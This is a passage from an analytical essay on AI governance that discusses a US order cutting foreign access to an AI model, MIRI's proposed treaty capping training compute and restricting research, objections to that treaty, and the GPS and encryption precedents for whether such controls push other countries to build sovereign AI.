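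The letter's legal basis is weak. Rozenshtein doubts that using a model over the internet is an "export", because the weights never leave the company's servers. Gizmodo quotes Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, who thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access. Anthropic complied without going to court, so no judge ruled on the letter. A company that expected to lose a whole line of business permanently would have more reason to sue.

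The order also temporarily interrupted research by barring foreign employees from the models they worked on. Rozenshtein warns that making such a control lasting would make it very hard for American companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on. Those researchers would leave because the rule excluded them, regardless of their views on AI safety, so this displacement would differ from the kind Belrose predicted.

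### MIRI's agreement and the countries outside it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that combines most of these methods, with a coalition led by the United States and China. The MIRI team behind it estimates that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the team thinks the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

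The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. These limits are so strict that Switzerland's Apertus and SK Telecom's A.X K2 would be illegal, and Motif 3 would fall almost exactly on the upper limit. Any group of more than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Under the earlier efficiency assumptions, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one, so the owner of a permitted private cluster could not do much harm quickly.

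The coalition would deny outsiders both chips and the machines for making them, and the chips outsiders already own would gradually wear out or become obsolete. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also suggests banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out, and offering members access to supervised computing and help with monitoring costs. The plan depends on countries that already own many chips joining early, since they could otherwise train large models for years before a ban on new supplies had much effect.

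The rules for people go further than the American rule of 2022. Members and their citizens could not fund, host, supervise, teach, publish or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement would still risk arrest. Inspectors would interview researchers at home, and the coalition would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

The proposed agreement would also pay for posts in safer research for people who used to build frontier models, which would make them more expensive for an outside programme to hire. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. At an assumed $500,000 a year each, 10,000 posts would cost $5 billion annually, about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter of 2026. The best-paid researchers earn far more, but even a much larger total would be small compared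 with the agreement's other costs. Of the proposal's measures, this one most directly addresses the worry that a halt would leave specialists with nothing legal to do at home.

The agreement restricts research because limits on training alone would not stay effective. The proposal assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. A research ban could slow this decline, which makes it the most necessary part of the agreement, but it is also the hardest part to verify because researchers can work on algorithms with far less equipment than a large training run needs.

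If a country outside the agreement moved towards superintelligence, members would start with sanctions, then interfere with its computers, and finally seize or disable its hardware. The MIRI team cites the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as a precedent. A member that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its large clusters and would face the same measures afterwards.

### Objections to the agreement

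Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, end the American lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They don't estimate the total cost. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the effort to a wartime alliance. It notes that the Second World War, at its peak, cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output, but expects the agreement to be much cheaper. Whether such sacrifices are worthwhile depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the risk well below the 10 per cent that the proposal often uses could reasonably reject it.

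The risk of conflict is a more serious problem, because enforcement could start the kind of war that the agreement is meant to prevent. Disabling a data centre could be disastrous if the country had nuclear weapons, though in a small country it might bring only protests. Inspectors could also be wrong about what a data centre was doing. If the United States or China left the agreement, nobody could safely force it to dismantle its clusters. Enforcement against those two would depend on each believing that continuing was too dangerous for itself and fearing what the other would do.

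Belrose fears that a pause enforced worldwide would give its enforcers too much power. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence would be worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict the publication of nuclear research, and they suggest narrow powers and multilateral oversight as safeguards.

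The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or never arrives, the agreement would create powers to track researchers and chips for very little benefit. The reply also barely addresses who would restrain the two governments leading the agreement. China already restricts travel by researchers' families without a treaty, and an international duty to keep experts away from foreign laboratories would give it a respectable reason to do more. A government worried about Belrose's objection could begin with funded posts and limits on hardware, which carry less of this danger than rules aimed at individuals.

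### Galileo and the encryption controls

Controls can also give other countries a reason to build what they can no longer rely on buying. Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest parallel to AI. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite decades of alliance with the United States, Russia revived GLONASS, and China built BeiDou. Together, these efforts cost tens of billions of dollars.

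Distrust of American control over GPS led Europe to build a rival, Galileo, but slowly. Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than sixteen years after the United States stopped degrading the GPS signal. A short American halt could end long before such a slow project delivered anything. AI projects can move faster, however, because a government can buy chips and hire people who have trained models before.

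The 1990s controls on encryption failed for a different reason. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the methods spread through academic papers and free software. In 1995 MIT Press published the code of the encryption program PGP as a book that people could legally take abroad. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

Open-weight models, like encryption software, can't be recalled once thousands of people have copied them. Closed weights are less exposed as long as their owners keep them secret, and chips can't be copied at all. The June order stopped foreigners from using Fable for 19 days, so the R Street Institute goes slightly too far in concluding that export controls work only where there is something physical to control. But the order was easy to enforce only because one company ran the model on its own servers.

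A government that restricted both models and chips would give other countries a strong motive to build their own while withholding the means. If it restricted only models, they would have both. China's response to the chip controls suggests that such a motive can outlast the restriction. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, when Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200, Beijing sought to protect demand for Chinese chips by discouraging Chinese laboratories from buying it, although it was better than anything they could get at home.

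### Did the June directive start a wave of new projects?

Several announcements followed the directive so quickly that they looked like responses. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as available without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted its own as free from the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was a coincidence. The directive may have affected when the developers released these models and how they promoted them, but it could not have prompted the training, which takes longer than a day or two.

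Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Analysts at CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were looking for less erratic suppliers. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees that Washington deliberately used a kill switch against Europe, and thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern. He seems to be right about the kill switch, because American users lost access too. But the GPS example suggests that a government may want an alternative even if it believes the cut-off wasn't aimed at it.

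There is much less sign of extra spending on frontier training. Britain pledged £400 million for sovereign computing in June, but governments usually take more than a few days to prepare such pledges. South Korea later planned a much more ambitious $3.5 billion programme, though its government attributed the plan to the limits of the national contest. The number of sovereign AI projects was already growing quickly before June. The European Union also joined the American-led Pax Silica initiative in late June, which suggests that its governments are not determined to escape American control.

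Some customers may replace one foreign supplier with another. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries worried about losing access will probably turn to Chinese models. Rio's model and several national ones are built on Alibaba's Qwen. A city that adapts Qwen no longer has to worry about an American order, but it depends on China for the next version.

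So far, the directive has probably produced more talk and more interest in open weights than new capacity. Less than six months have passed since June, too short a time to rule out a larger effect, and a year-long cut-off would be a much stronger push than the 19-day one. Evidence of a larger effect would be governments committing money to train models from scratch, especially in countries that had planned only to adapt someone else's.
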